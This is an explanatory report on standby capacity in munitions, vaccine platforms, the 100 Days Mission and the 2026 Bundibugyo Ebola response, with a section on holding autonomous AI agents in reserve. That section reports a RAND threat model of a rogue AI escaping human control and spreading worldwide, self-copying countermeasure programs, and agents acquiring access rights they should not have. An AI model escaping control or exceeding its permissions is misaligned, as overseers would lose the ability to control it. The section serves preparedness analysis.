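# Standby Capacity in Vaccines, Munitions and AI: What Makes a Held-Back Capability Fast

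## Holding capacity instead of stock

Governments prepare for emergencies in two main ways. The first is to stockpile finished goods, as the United States does with drugs and medical supplies in its Strategic National Stockpile. The second is to maintain standby capacity, which means keeping ready the factories, staff, designs and contracts needed to make or field a response quickly, without storing the response itself. A missile line that runs slowly in peacetime so that it can run fast in a war is standby capacity. So is a vaccine platform, a reusable way of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the pathogen changes. A more recent idea is to do the same with artificial intelligence, by preparing autonomous AI systems for defence but keeping them out of regular use until an emergency.

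A warm production line keeps running at a low rate, with its staff and suppliers active, while a cold line has stopped and must be restarted. The National Academies' *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022) uses a looser term, "warm basing", for a partly ready facility that has either the supplies or the trained staff in place.

In an emergency, a government can surge or mobilize. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt, 2026) defines a surge as a time-limited rise in output that does not require full-scale mobilization of the civilian economy. Mobilization converts civilian industry and labour to emergency production. American car makers did this on a small scale in 2020, when they built ventilators for COVID-19 patients. The National Academies committee notes that because nobody had prepared the car makers, they could make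 only simple transport models and not the intensive-care machines that doctors preferred.

### When to store and when to keep a line

To build a stockpile, the buyer pays for the plant, materials, labour and warehouse before an emergency. With standby capacity, the buyer pays for the plant in advance and for materials and labour only if an emergency occurs, but then has to wait for production.

Stock is therefore the better choice when planners know what the threat will be and the product keeps. It is available at once, and if it is cheap to store, there may be no reason to hold capacity. Stock works poorly when the product expires. The United States distributed large quantities of supplies from its stockpile during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, and Congress never appropriated the money to replace them. When states asked for help in March 2020, the supplies left from 2009 had expired.

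Stored goods can also become obsolete without decaying. In Ukraine, small radio-controlled drones have quickly lost effectiveness, and forces have moved to jam-resistant and fibre-optic versions. A warehouse of the older drones would be of little use even if they all still worked. In *Industrial Athleticism*, Alek Jovovic and A.J. Dilts of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommend storing enough of the weapons that age this fast for the first months of a conflict and spending the rest of the money on designs, tooling and the ability to build.

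Capacity is the only option when nobody yet knows what the threat is. No one can store a vaccine against an unidentified virus, so the 100 Days Mission aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat, rather than to stockpile doses. But capacity doesn't help with products that take longer to build than the emergency lasts. Jovovic and Dilts put large warships and crewed aircraft in this group. For these, a country fights with the ones it has, so preparation means spare parts and repair yards.

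A middle course is to store components and finish the product later. The computer maker Dell did this, holding chips, screens and keyboards and assembling them to order. Jovovic and Dilts imagine warehouses of half-complete missiles without sensors, so that the military can decide their function once it knows its opponent. Even a planner who prefers pure capacity has to hold some components, because a factory can't produce anything without inputs. The National Academies committee insists that either every stage of the supply chain must have spare capacity, or someone must store the inputs for the stages that lack it.

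### Where the time goes

How long a response takes depends on five steps. Detection ends when someone recognises the threat, and decision ends when someone with authority orders the response. Start-up lasts from that order until the first new unit appears. Ramp-up is the climb from there to full output (on a warm line, which needs no start-up, it covers the whole period between the decision to expand and full output). Delivery gets the product to the people who need it. Where each step has to wait for the one before, the times add:

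response time = detection + decision + start-up + ramp-up + delivery

This is the time needed to reach a full response. Some help arrives earlier, because a production line ships its first units long before it reaches its full rate.

Jobs within a step often run in parallel, so the step takes as long as its longest job. A factory that needs new staff, test equipment and a scarce component can pursue all three at once, and it opens when the slowest is done. In both munitions and vaccines, the slowest is often a long-lead item, a component that takes so long to obtain that it determines how long the whole product takes. Spending more to hire staff faster won't speed up production if the component arrives a year after they do.

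Spending on readiness can either shorten a step or move it to before the emergency. Local inventory shortens delivery but costs more than pooled inventory, according to another National Academies publication. Loidolt's proposals for the Pentagon mostly move steps earlier. Loidolt wants Congress to let the military buy and store long-lead materials before it has ordered any weapons that would use them. Loidolt also wants officials to agree in advance which actions by an adversary would trigger a surge, which would leave less to debate at the decision step.

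### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an emergency creates a need for 1,000 units a month. A warm line is making 300 a month when the order comes, and its output rises steadily to 1,000 over 12 months. The monthly shortfall shrinks steadily from 700 units to zero, so the total shortfall is half of 700 × 12, or 4,200 units.

A cold line makes nothing for 24 months, and then its output rises steadily from 0 to 1,000 units a month over another 12. Compared with a line running at 1,000 units a month throughout, it makes 24,000 fewer units during the start-up and half of 1,000 × 12, or 6,000, fewer during the ramp-up, for a total shortfall of 30,000.

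Suppose the 24-month start-up consists of three jobs done in parallel: obtaining one component takes 24 months, training staff takes nine and installing test equipment takes six. Training staff in three months instead of nine would not shorten the start-up, but buying the component before the emergency would cut it to nine months and halve the shortfall.

| Line | Months with no output | Ramp-up | Shortfall (units) |
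|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0 | 300 to 1,000 a month over 12 months | 4,200 |
| Cold | 24 | 0 to 1,000 a month over 12 months | 30,000 |
| Cold, component already in store | 9 | 0 to 1,000 a month over 12 months | 15,000 |

Each production line still needs enough stock to cover the shortfall if everyone is to be supplied. Capacity reduces the need for stock but does not remove it. For products that are expensive to store, the National Academies committee similarly concluded that stock should cover the time it takes to ramp up production.

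Delays in detecting the need or deciding to respond increase the shortfall. Each month between the need arising and the order adds 700 units with the warm line and 1,000 with the cold one.

Expiry adds to the cold line's disadvantage. If the product lasts three years, the owner of the warm line must replace 1,400 units of stock a year, and the line already makes 3,600. The owner of the cold line must replace 10,000 a year, and would have to turn the cold line into a warm one to make them. A cold line with a large stock therefore makes sense only for products that store well or that someone else is still making.

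### Threats that grow

The example assumes a steady need, so every month of delay costs about the same. Epidemics do not behave this way in their early phase, and neither does software that copies itself from machine to machine. If a threat doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by 2^(*t*/*d*). Four weeks' delay doubles a threat whose doubling time is four weeks. It multiplies a threat that doubles weekly by 16. A week saved then halves the problem, whether the saving comes from a better factory or from an official who answers the telephone. (The formula fails once the threat starts to run out of people to infect or machines to enter.)

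Stockpiles also cannot keep up for long with demand that grows exponentially, though they can bridge a gap of known length. If demand begins at *N* units a day and doubles every *d* days, the total consumed by day *t* is (*Nd*/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/*d*) − 1). Once that total is large, doubling the stockpile makes it last only about *d* days longer.

The time available to respond can shrink during the wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work needs less and less time to reach the frontier. In the paper's worked scenario, a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. The other country has that long to respond, minus any delay in carrying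 out its response. A response that takes eight months in all would be in time at the start of the pause but too late after two years. The figures are illustrative and don't estimate any real country's position, but the mechanism matters for any standby plan whose opponent is improving, because planners have to keep checking whether their response is still fast enough.

### Holding autonomous AI in reserve

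Tool AI answers questions or performs bounded tasks and leaves decisions to people. An autonomous AI agent pursues a goal over many steps without approval for each one. The proposal is to use tool AI every day and hold autonomous agents in reserve as a standby capability, prepared for defence.

The boundary is blurry in practice, because firms disagree about what an agent is, as CSIS's *Lost in Definition* documents, and autonomy comes in degrees. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scale that runs from systems that only propose an action for a person to approve, through systems that handle well-defined subtasks, to systems that run continuously, subject only to a human override. The Pentagon's Agent Network, covered in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), belongs near the bottom of that scale despite its name, because it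 scans intelligence feeds and offers commanders options but does not select targets on its own. Its targeting role is that of tool AI, as the term is used here, while the reserve would hold systems from the top of the scale.

Much of the case for holding such systems back is that nobody can yet predict their behaviour well enough. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agentic AI. In its announcement, the American agency, CISA (2026), warned of agents gaining access rights they should not have and of gaps in accountability. The agencies recommended agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). A passage quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky* tells organisations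 to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Military writers also worry about speed. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that if agents drive command decisions, fast systems on both sides could react to each other and escalate before any human understood what was happening.

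Others would go further and not build the most capable agents at all. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues against building autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people, because it would end up in control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty to halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe applications. These writers would agree with the reserve idea only in part. A government has to build an agent before it can hold it back, and they would want to prevent a reserve of very capable agents.

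The opposing camp argues that defenders need agents at work now. SecurityWeek quotes the White House cyber strategy as promising to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to scale up network defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) dates the strategy to 6 March 2026. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the technical argument that most safeguards against AI-driven attacks are preset limits on a model's training data, outputs or users, and depend on assumptions about what attackers can do. An attacker with a capable agent can adapt until those assumptions fail, so defenders need agents that can adapt too. For physical combat, the argument is about lives and money. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that rescuing the two crew members of an American F-15E that went down over Iran in April 2026 involved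 155 aircraft.

Defenders have so far stayed more cautious than attackers. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive systems it covered could carry out at least some actions autonomously, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. The difference in what they do is larger than those figures suggest, because the defensive systems mostly sort alerts and run predefined repairs, while the offensive ones more often chain steps into a complete attack. The survey attributes much of the gap to deliberate restraint by developers. A reserve would be one way to keep that restraint in normal times without giving up the stronger response. Whether it could work depends on the arithmetic above. The advocates of daily deployment are right if an attack doubles every few hours and the agents take a week to start. But if the agents can start in minutes, daily use adds risk and gains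 little speed, though it may still teach the defenders something.

The closest published idea to an emergency-only AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what a government could release against an AI that had escaped human control and spread worldwide. One option is a program that would copy itself widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another is "hunter/killer AI", which would find the rogue AI on infected machines and remove it. Vermeer classes both as tool AI because their designers would restrict their agency, but programs that spread and fight on their own are autonomous agents by the definition used here. Vermeer also notes that the controls that keep such a system obedient might make it lose to an opponent without any. The defending AI could, however,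 have whole data centres set aside for it, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power machine by machine. Vermeer calls these tools highly speculative and does not estimate their cost, and nobody appears to have published a costed plan for such a reserve.

The early steps of the response are also unprepared. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the decision step from an exercise that the RAND team ran four times, in which participants played senior US security officials during a huge cyberattack. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they could not choose one until they knew who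 was responsible. They also wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, but told the RAND team that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one.

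## Vaccine platforms and the 100 Days Mission

A vaccine platform can serve as standby capacity because the developer can insert a new genetic sequence and keep the same chemistry, equipment and filling line. This shortens manufacturing a lot but the whole process much less, because the longest step is testing whether the vaccine works.

### From genetic sequence to filled vial

mRNA and viral-vector vaccines both start from the virus's genetic sequence. Scientists use it to choose an antigen, the part of the virus that the immune system should learn to recognise. For a coronavirus this is the spike, the protein with which the virus attaches to human cells and enters them. Neither vaccine contains the spike itself. Each carries instructions for making it, and the recipient's own cells follow them.

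In an mRNA vaccine, the instructions are a molecule of messenger RNA. In *The Need for Manufacturing Speed*, Anyadiegwu, Hesselink and Kromann describe how manufacturers produce it. (All three work for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, or CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development.) Manufacturers insert the gene for the antigen into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and grow it in bacteria, which copy the plasmid as they multiply. They extract the plasmids, remove bacterial proteins and toxins, and cut each ring open to get a straight template. Enzymes then copy the template into mRNA in a tank that contains no living cells. Manufacturers purify the mRNA and mix it with fats to form lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets that carry it into the recipient's cells. Finally, they fill the vials and test the batch.

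A viral-vector vaccine uses a disabled virus to deliver the gene for the antigen. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines against COVID-19 used adenoviruses, a group that causes mild respiratory infections. Developers delete some of the adenovirus's genes and insert the antigen gene. The altered virus can enter a cell and deliver the gene but can't multiply there, so manufacturers have to grow it in cells that supply the missing function. They make a small seed stock of the virus, use it to infect large vats of those cells, then harvest and purify the virus and fill the vials.

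| Step | mRNA vaccine | Viral-vector vaccine | Does it change with the pathogen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the antigen and write its gene | Usually a surface protein | Usually a surface protein | Yes |
| Make the starting material | Plasmid DNA grown in bacteria | Seed stock of the altered virus | New material, same method |
| Produce in bulk | Enzymes copy DNA into mRNA | Cells in vats multiply the virus | Little |
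| Purify and formulate | Lipid nanoparticles | Liquid solution | Little |
| Fill vials | Standard filling line | Standard filling line | No |
| Test the batch | Sterility, purity, identity, potency | The same, plus a search for stray viruses | Identity and potency tests do |

The slow steps are mostly the ones that rely on living cells. For mRNA vaccines the bottleneck is making the plasmid, and for viral-vector vaccines it is making the seed stock. Protein vaccines, which contain the antigen itself, can be slower still, because developing a line of mammalian cells to make the protein usually takes four to six months. CEPI is funding attempts to eliminate these steps. The company DNA Script is automating the production of synthetic DNA, which could replace the plasmid, and the South African company Afrigen is making a Rift Valley fever vaccine from both synthetic and plasmid DNA to compare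 them.

Testing is slow too. In the standard sterility test, technicians keep samples in culture for up to 14 days to see whether anything grows. Faster tests detect ATP, the molecule that living cells use for energy. The potency test often needs antibodies or other reagents specific to the antigen, so for a new virus someone has to develop them first.

### What a prototype vaccine adds

A platform gives the developer a way to deliver an antigen, but the developer must still work out which antigen to use, in what form and at what dose. Researchers make prototype vaccines to answer those questions before an emergency, using one member of a virus family to learn about its relatives.

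COVID-19 vaccines benefited from this kind of work on two earlier coronaviruses, the SARS virus of 2002 and the MERS virus of 2012. The coronavirus spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and many of the antibodies that best block infection recognise the shape it has before fusion. A spike made on its own tends to flip into the later shape, but researchers working on MERS found that changing two of its amino acids held it in the earlier one. When SARS-CoV-2 appeared, Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech made the same change at the matching place in the new spike. Moderna could also draw on animal and toxicology data from its work on MERS, Zika and other viruses.

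Fewer than 30 virus families are known to cause disease in humans, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), so building a library of prototype vaccines for the most dangerous ones is a finite task. If developers have already tested the prototype in people, they have a good idea of the dose and the common side effects. They also have laboratory tests and animal models to adapt. Regulators can review the unchanging part of the platform in advance and keep the data in a master file, so the developer submits only what is new in an emergency.

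Developing prototype vaccines in advance has limits. Decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine, and more preparation may not make the next difficult virus easier to vaccinate against. Related viruses can also differ in important ways, and even variants of SARS-CoV-2 differed in how well they escaped the immune response. It is also unclear who will pay for the prototypes, since most will target viruses that never cause a pandemic and will have no market.

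### Where the 326 days went

Chinese scientists released the genetic sequence of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The company had its first batch on day 42 and injected its first volunteer on 16 March, day 65. On 2 December, day 326, Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, the first to be authorised by what the World Health Organization calls a stringent regulatory authority.

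| Vaccine | First volunteer (day) | Start of final-stage trial (day) | First stringent authorisation (day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 103 | 198 | 326 |
| Moderna | 65 | 198 | 342 |
| AstraZeneca | 103 | 138 | 354 |

The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took 326 days: 103 before the first injection, 95 in early trials, and 128 in the final trial and the regulator's review. Human testing and review therefore took 223 days, just over two thirds of the total. Designing the vaccine, which meant choosing the antigen and writing its gene, took only days.

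An early lead in the laboratory made little difference. Moderna injected its first volunteer 38 days before Pfizer-BioNTech, but it ran its early trials separately, which took 19 weeks. Pfizer-BioNTech tested several candidates and doses side by side in a merged trial, which took 13 weeks. Both companies began their final trials on 27 July. AstraZeneca had started a combined second- and final-stage trial two months before that, but its vaccine was the last of the three to be authorised.

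The final trial, Phase III, is hard to speed up. Half the volunteers might receive the vaccine and half a placebo, and researchers can't compare the groups until enough people have fallen ill. They can get cases sooner by enrolling more people or running the trial where the virus is spreading. Pfizer enrolled 30,000 volunteers in 54 days, and AstraZeneca opened sites in Brazil and South Africa when cases in the northern hemisphere were low. But researchers still have to wait for the vaccine to take effect and for infections to cause symptoms.

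Phase III trials usually take 26 to 48 months, but those for the first COVID-19 vaccines took about four. Regulatory filing and review, which usually take a year, took less than a month. Much of the gain came from cutting idle time. CEPI found that developers reduced the gaps between activities, such as handovers and committee reviews, from roughly 12 months to under three weeks. Pfizer had a final, cleaned database 22 hours after the last case entries in its trial, when this normally takes three to six weeks.

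Developers also ran steps in parallel that they would normally run in sequence. AstraZeneca began commercial-scale production in early summer 2020, while it was still testing the vaccine. This at-risk manufacture made sense only because governments and other funders were prepared to pay for doses that might have to be thrown away. Some funding for the underlying technology had come years earlier. In 2016 the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) awarded Moderna up to $125 million to develop mRNA vaccines against Zika. Before the pandemic, CEPI had committed up to $19 million to developing Oxford University's vector, later the basis of the AstraZeneca vaccine, for use against Nipah, Lassa fever and MERS.

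By the time Britain authorised the first vaccine, the world had recorded more than 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 8.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if vaccines had been available within 100 days of the sequence's release. CEPI commissioned the work and summarises it in *The 100 Days Mission*. The estimate assumes that vaccines were available, which requires factories and distribution as well as authorisation.

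### How to get from 326 days to 100

CEPI proposed that vaccines should be ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic pathogen. G7 leaders endorsed the goal at Carbis Bay, England, in 2021, and the G20 did so in Rome later that year. The wider 100 Days Mission also covers tests and treatments. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, a temporary body, reports on progress each year, most recently in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026).

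In *From pandemic to preparedness*, Lucera (2026), CEPI's director of strategy, stresses that the 100 days start only after someone has detected and characterised the threat. The target also stops well short of vaccinating the world, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank, has called for a "second 100 days mission" to produce and distribute vaccines at scale.

In its 2022 study with the consulting firm McKinsey, CEPI worked out what the goal would require. The researchers interviewed 46 people, half from vaccine developers and the rest mainly from international institutions and regulators. They also reconstructed the timelines of the COVID-19 vaccines and listed 37 innovations that had sped up the work. These fell into five groups: earlier knowledge of pathogens and platforms, new ways of organising trials and production, faster operations, collaboration, and continuous review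 by regulators.

No developer had used all the best methods at once. CEPI estimated that a developer who did could get a vaccine authorised in 250 to 300 days, if the virus was related to a familiar one and the platform was already in use or development.

| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines (weeks) | Best existing methods (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory tests and first batch | 9–14 | 5–7 |
| Early human trials | 13–19 | 13–15 |
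| Phase III trial | 16 | 15 |
| Filing and review | 5 | 3 |

The figures in the last column add up to 36 to 40 weeks, or 252 to 280 days, of which the Phase III trial takes 105. As long as regulators require a trial of that length before authorisation, a vaccine can't be authorised within 100 days, even if its developer designs and manufactures it instantly.

CEPI's 100-day plan therefore changes what has to happen before authorisation. Developers would spend about five weeks adapting a prototype and making the first batches, then about eight weeks testing the vaccine in a rapidly growing group of volunteers. Regulators would review the data as they came in and then take about a week to decide, for a total of about 98 days.

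The 100-day schedule has almost no slack. CEPI allows five weeks for making the first mRNA batches, but elsewhere gives a range of five to seven weeks for initial manufacturing on a familiar platform. Seven weeks would push the total to 112 days. The standard sterility test can take two of the five weeks, which is why CEPI is interested in faster tests. The eight weeks of testing assume a single dose, because a second dose four weeks later would take up half that time.

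The 100-day figure also applies only to the best case, such as a new SARS-type coronavirus for which developers already have a well-understood prototype. If developers lack the earlier data needed to skip the first human trials, CEPI expects the response to take 150 to 180 days. If they also can't shorten Phase III, it expects 200 to 230 days. These estimates rest mainly on interviews with industry experts, and CEPI acknowledges that they depend on tight coordination between separate processes, which requires a lot of preparation.

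### What has to exist beforehand

CEPI's plan has five prerequisites, including the library of prototype vaccines and a worldwide network of trial sites and laboratories with agreed procedures and trained staff. Pfizer had a similar network in 2020 through an existing partnership with the research contractor ICON, and recruited more than 44,000 people at 153 sites. Such a network has to run ordinary trials between emergencies to keep its staff.

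Trials would also go faster if researchers could tell sooner whether a vaccine had worked. They normally wait 14 to 21 days to see a full immune response. CEPI wants them to find biomarkers, measurable signs in the blood, that predict protection earlier. Nobody yet understands the biology well enough to do this, so money and organisation alone may not solve the problem.

Surveillance has to improve as well. Developers need to know who is most at risk before choosing trial volunteers, and regulators need to know how deadly the disease is before weighing the risks of a vaccine. CEPI wants countries to agree in advance on the thresholds for a global alert. A government has a reason not to raise an alert if it expects other countries to respond by closing their borders.

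The remaining prerequisite is the ability to make and check the first doses quickly and then produce many more. CEPI proposes a network of "warm" factories, the vaccine equivalent of a warm line, which would be ready to switch to a pandemic vaccine within days or weeks. They would need reserved capacity, stocks of raw materials, experienced staff, and procedures for taking over another company's process. CEPI expects warm factories to shorten the timeline by only one or two weeks, whereas starting production in parallel with the trials saves about two months. Warm factories help more after authorisation, when CEPI expects manufacturing capacity to be the limit on how many people get vaccinated.

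The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded that plants without routine production lose their skilled workers, operational readiness and regulatory standing. One solution is to have the factory make other products in normal times. Sanofi has completed plants in France and Singapore that can make up to four vaccines or biological medicines at once and switch products in under two weeks, compared with months at a conventional plant.

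For a few known viruses, developers can skip the first five weeks by storing experimental doses. When Rwanda announced a Marburg outbreak in 2024, health workers began receiving an investigational vaccine within ten days because the Sabin Vaccine Institute had doses ready. CEPI, Oxford University and the Serum Institute of India are building a similar reserve against Nipah. Such a reserve is small and works only against a virus that someone has already prepared for.

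### Authorisation before proof of protection

CEPI thinks that authorising a vaccine within 100 days would probably require regulators to rely on evidence of a strong immune response, before anyone had shown that vaccinated people were less likely to fall ill. In the best case, a very large single-dose trial might yield some evidence of protection within eight weeks.

The objection is that a vaccine can produce antibodies without protecting anyone, and in rare cases can make a later infection worse. A short trial is also poor at finding uncommon side effects. If 3,000 people receive a vaccine, there is about a 95% chance of at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, but only a 26% chance for one that affects one in 10,000. Eight weeks also leaves little time for delayed effects to appear. An emergency programme could vaccinate millions of people before researchers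 discovered a problem, and people who felt misled might refuse the next vaccine.

CEPI proposes limiting who receives the vaccine at first. Regulators would take this route only for a dangerous disease and would begin with the people most at risk from it. Trials to measure protection would continue, and regulators would widen authorisation as the results came in. Data from earlier vaccines on the same platform would help distinguish side effects of the platform from those of the new antigen. CEPI also says that nobody should use the plan until scientific advances have removed the most serious risks, and that its study did not fully assess the trade-offs between safety and efficacy.

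CEPI's precedents include the annual flu vaccine updates, which regulators approve without a new trial of protection, and the Omicron versions of the COVID-19 vaccines, which they handled similarly. Both were updates to vaccines that had already protected large numbers of people, so they are a good guide to how regulators might treat a vaccine against another close relative of SARS-CoV-2, but a poor guide for a virus whose prototype vaccine has never been used in a real outbreak.

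In 2020, China and Russia authorised vaccines without waiting for efficacy data. China authorised the Sinopharm vaccine on 22 July, a week after its Phase III trial began and 133 days before Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Russia authorised Sputnik V on 11 August, before its Phase III trial had started. CEPI sees no evident harm from these decisions, though no stringent regulator did the same. The decisions show how much time a government can gain by authorising early, but they are weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because acceptable results from a few vaccines are a poor guide to how often others would turn out badly.

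CEPI also cited as a precedent Valneva's chikungunya vaccine, for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed to accept an immune response as evidence. The vaccine reached the market in 2023. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that the FDA suspended it in August 2025 after serious adverse events, mostly in people over 65. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, so its side effects don't carry over to mRNA vaccines. But it shows a difficulty with vaccinating the people at highest risk first. The old and the frail may be in most danger from both the disease and the vaccine, and a regulator with only eight weeks of data may not be able to tell which danger is greater.

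### Readiness in 2026

In its latest assessment, published on 27 January 2026, the secretariat judged that the 100-day target was not yet achievable in many areas. Its scorecard covers 13 pathogens, chosen to represent the virus families that most worry the World Health Organization. Vaccines are further along than tests or treatments. There are 18 approved vaccines against H5N1 bird flu, but the secretariat found no treatment approved or in human trials. For Hantaan virus, which represents the hantavirus family, it found no products of any kind approved or in clinical trials.

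Ten vaccine candidates entered Phase I trials during the assessment period, but only one, for mpox, moved into Phase III. Late-stage trials still depend on outbreaks, because protection can't be measured directly without infections. Regulators can instead license vaccines using an agreed immune marker, but the secretariat found no new use of such markers in the past year. A prototype that hasn't had enough human testing to establish its safety and dose can't support a 100-day response, and puts its virus family in CEPI's 150-day category or worse.

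Funding was already falling before the large cuts of 2025. In the 2024 financial year, spending on research into COVID-19 tests, treatments and vaccines fell by 18%, and spending on the other pathogens tracked in earlier scorecards fell by 29%. Funding for vaccine research fell by only 8% overall, but it fell by 44% for MERS, a virus whose study had been very useful in 2020. The United States was the largest funder for ten of the 13 pathogens and paid for nearly all the research on MERS and Marburg.

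That dependence became a problem in August 2025, when BARDA, which had backed Moderna's early work, ended 22 mRNA projects. The government valued them at $500 million, probably the maximum the contracts could have paid. Madad, in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, blames the decision on the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and calls it a dangerous reversal of scientific progress. The United States accounts for 72% of the mRNA candidates in clinical development, so other countries can't easily make up the loss. The US government also closed Project NextGen, a programme for better coronavirus vaccines, and a group of antiviral research centres. Britain, France and Germany are cutting their spending on global health too.

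In another sign of changing American priorities, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose scientists co-designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, were ordered to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. But the government has not ruled out mRNA altogether. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* page reports that an FDA panel unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine. A vaccine that people buy every winter would help keep mRNA factories and their workers busy without a preparedness budget, though it would not pay for prototype vaccines against rarer viruses.

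CEPI's next strategy, for 2027 to 2031, follows the approach of its 2022 study. CEPI will fund vaccines for dangerous viruses and their families, adaptable platforms, and networks that can start work quickly. The strategy needs $3.6 billion, of which CEPI had secured $1.1 billion when the strategy was launched. On 21 September 2026, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million in pledges from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain. In the strategy, CEPI (2026) describes the 100 Days Mission as achievable in the "not-too-distant future".

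More money would fill some of the gaps in the library and the factories, but it would not show whether they can work together quickly. The secretariat found that the systems for coordinating a response and activating it rapidly "remain under-tested". Developers can rehearse much of this without a pandemic by timing themselves as they take an unfamiliar sequence through the factory and the paperwork. The 2026 Ebola epidemic has since forced some developers to do this in a real outbreak.

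## The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic as a test of vaccine readiness

Bundibugyo virus is one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. Scientists identified it in Uganda in 2007, and before 2026 it had caused only two small outbreaks. The third outbreak, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), has become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record, after the 2014–2016 epidemic in West Africa. By 7 December 2026 the DRC had confirmed more than 12,700 cases and 6,330 deaths, according to Epicentre's *Ebola in DRC* (2026).

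The epidemic was a reasonable test of the 100 Days Mission. No one had a finished vaccine against Bundibugyo, but the virus belongs to the well-studied filovirus family, and CEPI already had agreements with the factories and laboratories it would need. The first volunteer received a new vaccine within ten weeks of the declaration of an international emergency, but more than four months later nobody knew whether the vaccine protected people.

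### From the first samples to the efficacy trial

The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. Six days later, a laboratory in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, tested the first samples on a GeneXpert, the automated machine the DRC relies on to detect Ebola. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they came back negative, as did more samples a couple of weeks later. The machine's test detects Zaire virus, the cause of most Ebola outbreaks, but not Bundibugyo.

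On 5 May the World Health Organization (WHO) received an alert about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days. Officials eventually sent samples to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, where a broader test found an ebolavirus and sequencing identified it as Bundibugyo. The DRC declared an outbreak on 15 May. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, according to WHO (2026).

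WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, which the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS) counted as day zero of its 100-day clock. Within three days CEPI activated six networks it had set up in advance, covering immunology laboratories, animal testing, epidemiology, manufacturing, clinical trials and regulation. On 1 June, CEPI (2026) announced up to $61.8 million for three vaccines being developed by Oxford University, Moderna and the non-profit IAVI.

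Oxford injected its first volunteer on 24 July, 80 days after the alert to WHO, and Moderna followed on 4 August. Progress then slowed, and CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that on 25 August, day 100, both vaccines were in Phase I trials while the organisers of the efficacy trial were still writing its protocol and assembling their consortium.

That trial, called Tumaini, opened in Bunia on 23 October, day 159 (Xinhua, *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues*, 2026). Researchers find contacts of confirmed patients and offer them a vaccine, a method known as ring vaccination. They can add new vaccines without starting a new trial. They began with Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against Zaire virus, then first gave Oxford's vaccine on 30 November, day 197, and Moderna's on 7 December.

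### Three candidates and no finished prototype

Before the outbreak, nobody had tested a Bundibugyo vaccine in people or made doses suitable for human use. The main obstacle was commercial rather than scientific. Experimental vaccines had protected monkeys from the virus in a study published in 2013 (Infection Control Today, 2026), but the outbreaks of 2007 and 2012 were too small to create a market, so no company developed the vaccines further. Kelland and Geddes (2026), in *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*, call this a clear case of market failure.

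CEPI's three candidates therefore started with different strengths.

| | Oxford / Serum Institute of India | Moderna | IAVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | ChAdOx1, a chimpanzee adenovirus vector | mRNA | rVSV, a vector based on a livestock virus |
| Earlier work on related viruses | Marburg vaccine tested in animals | Research on related Ebola viruses | Same vector as Ervebo |
| Evidence against Bundibugyo at the start | No published animal data | Limited laboratory and animal data | One dose protected every monkey in a small study |
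| Doses fit for human use at the start | None | None | None |
| Initial CEPI funding | Up to $8.6 million | Up to $50 million | Up to $3.2 million |
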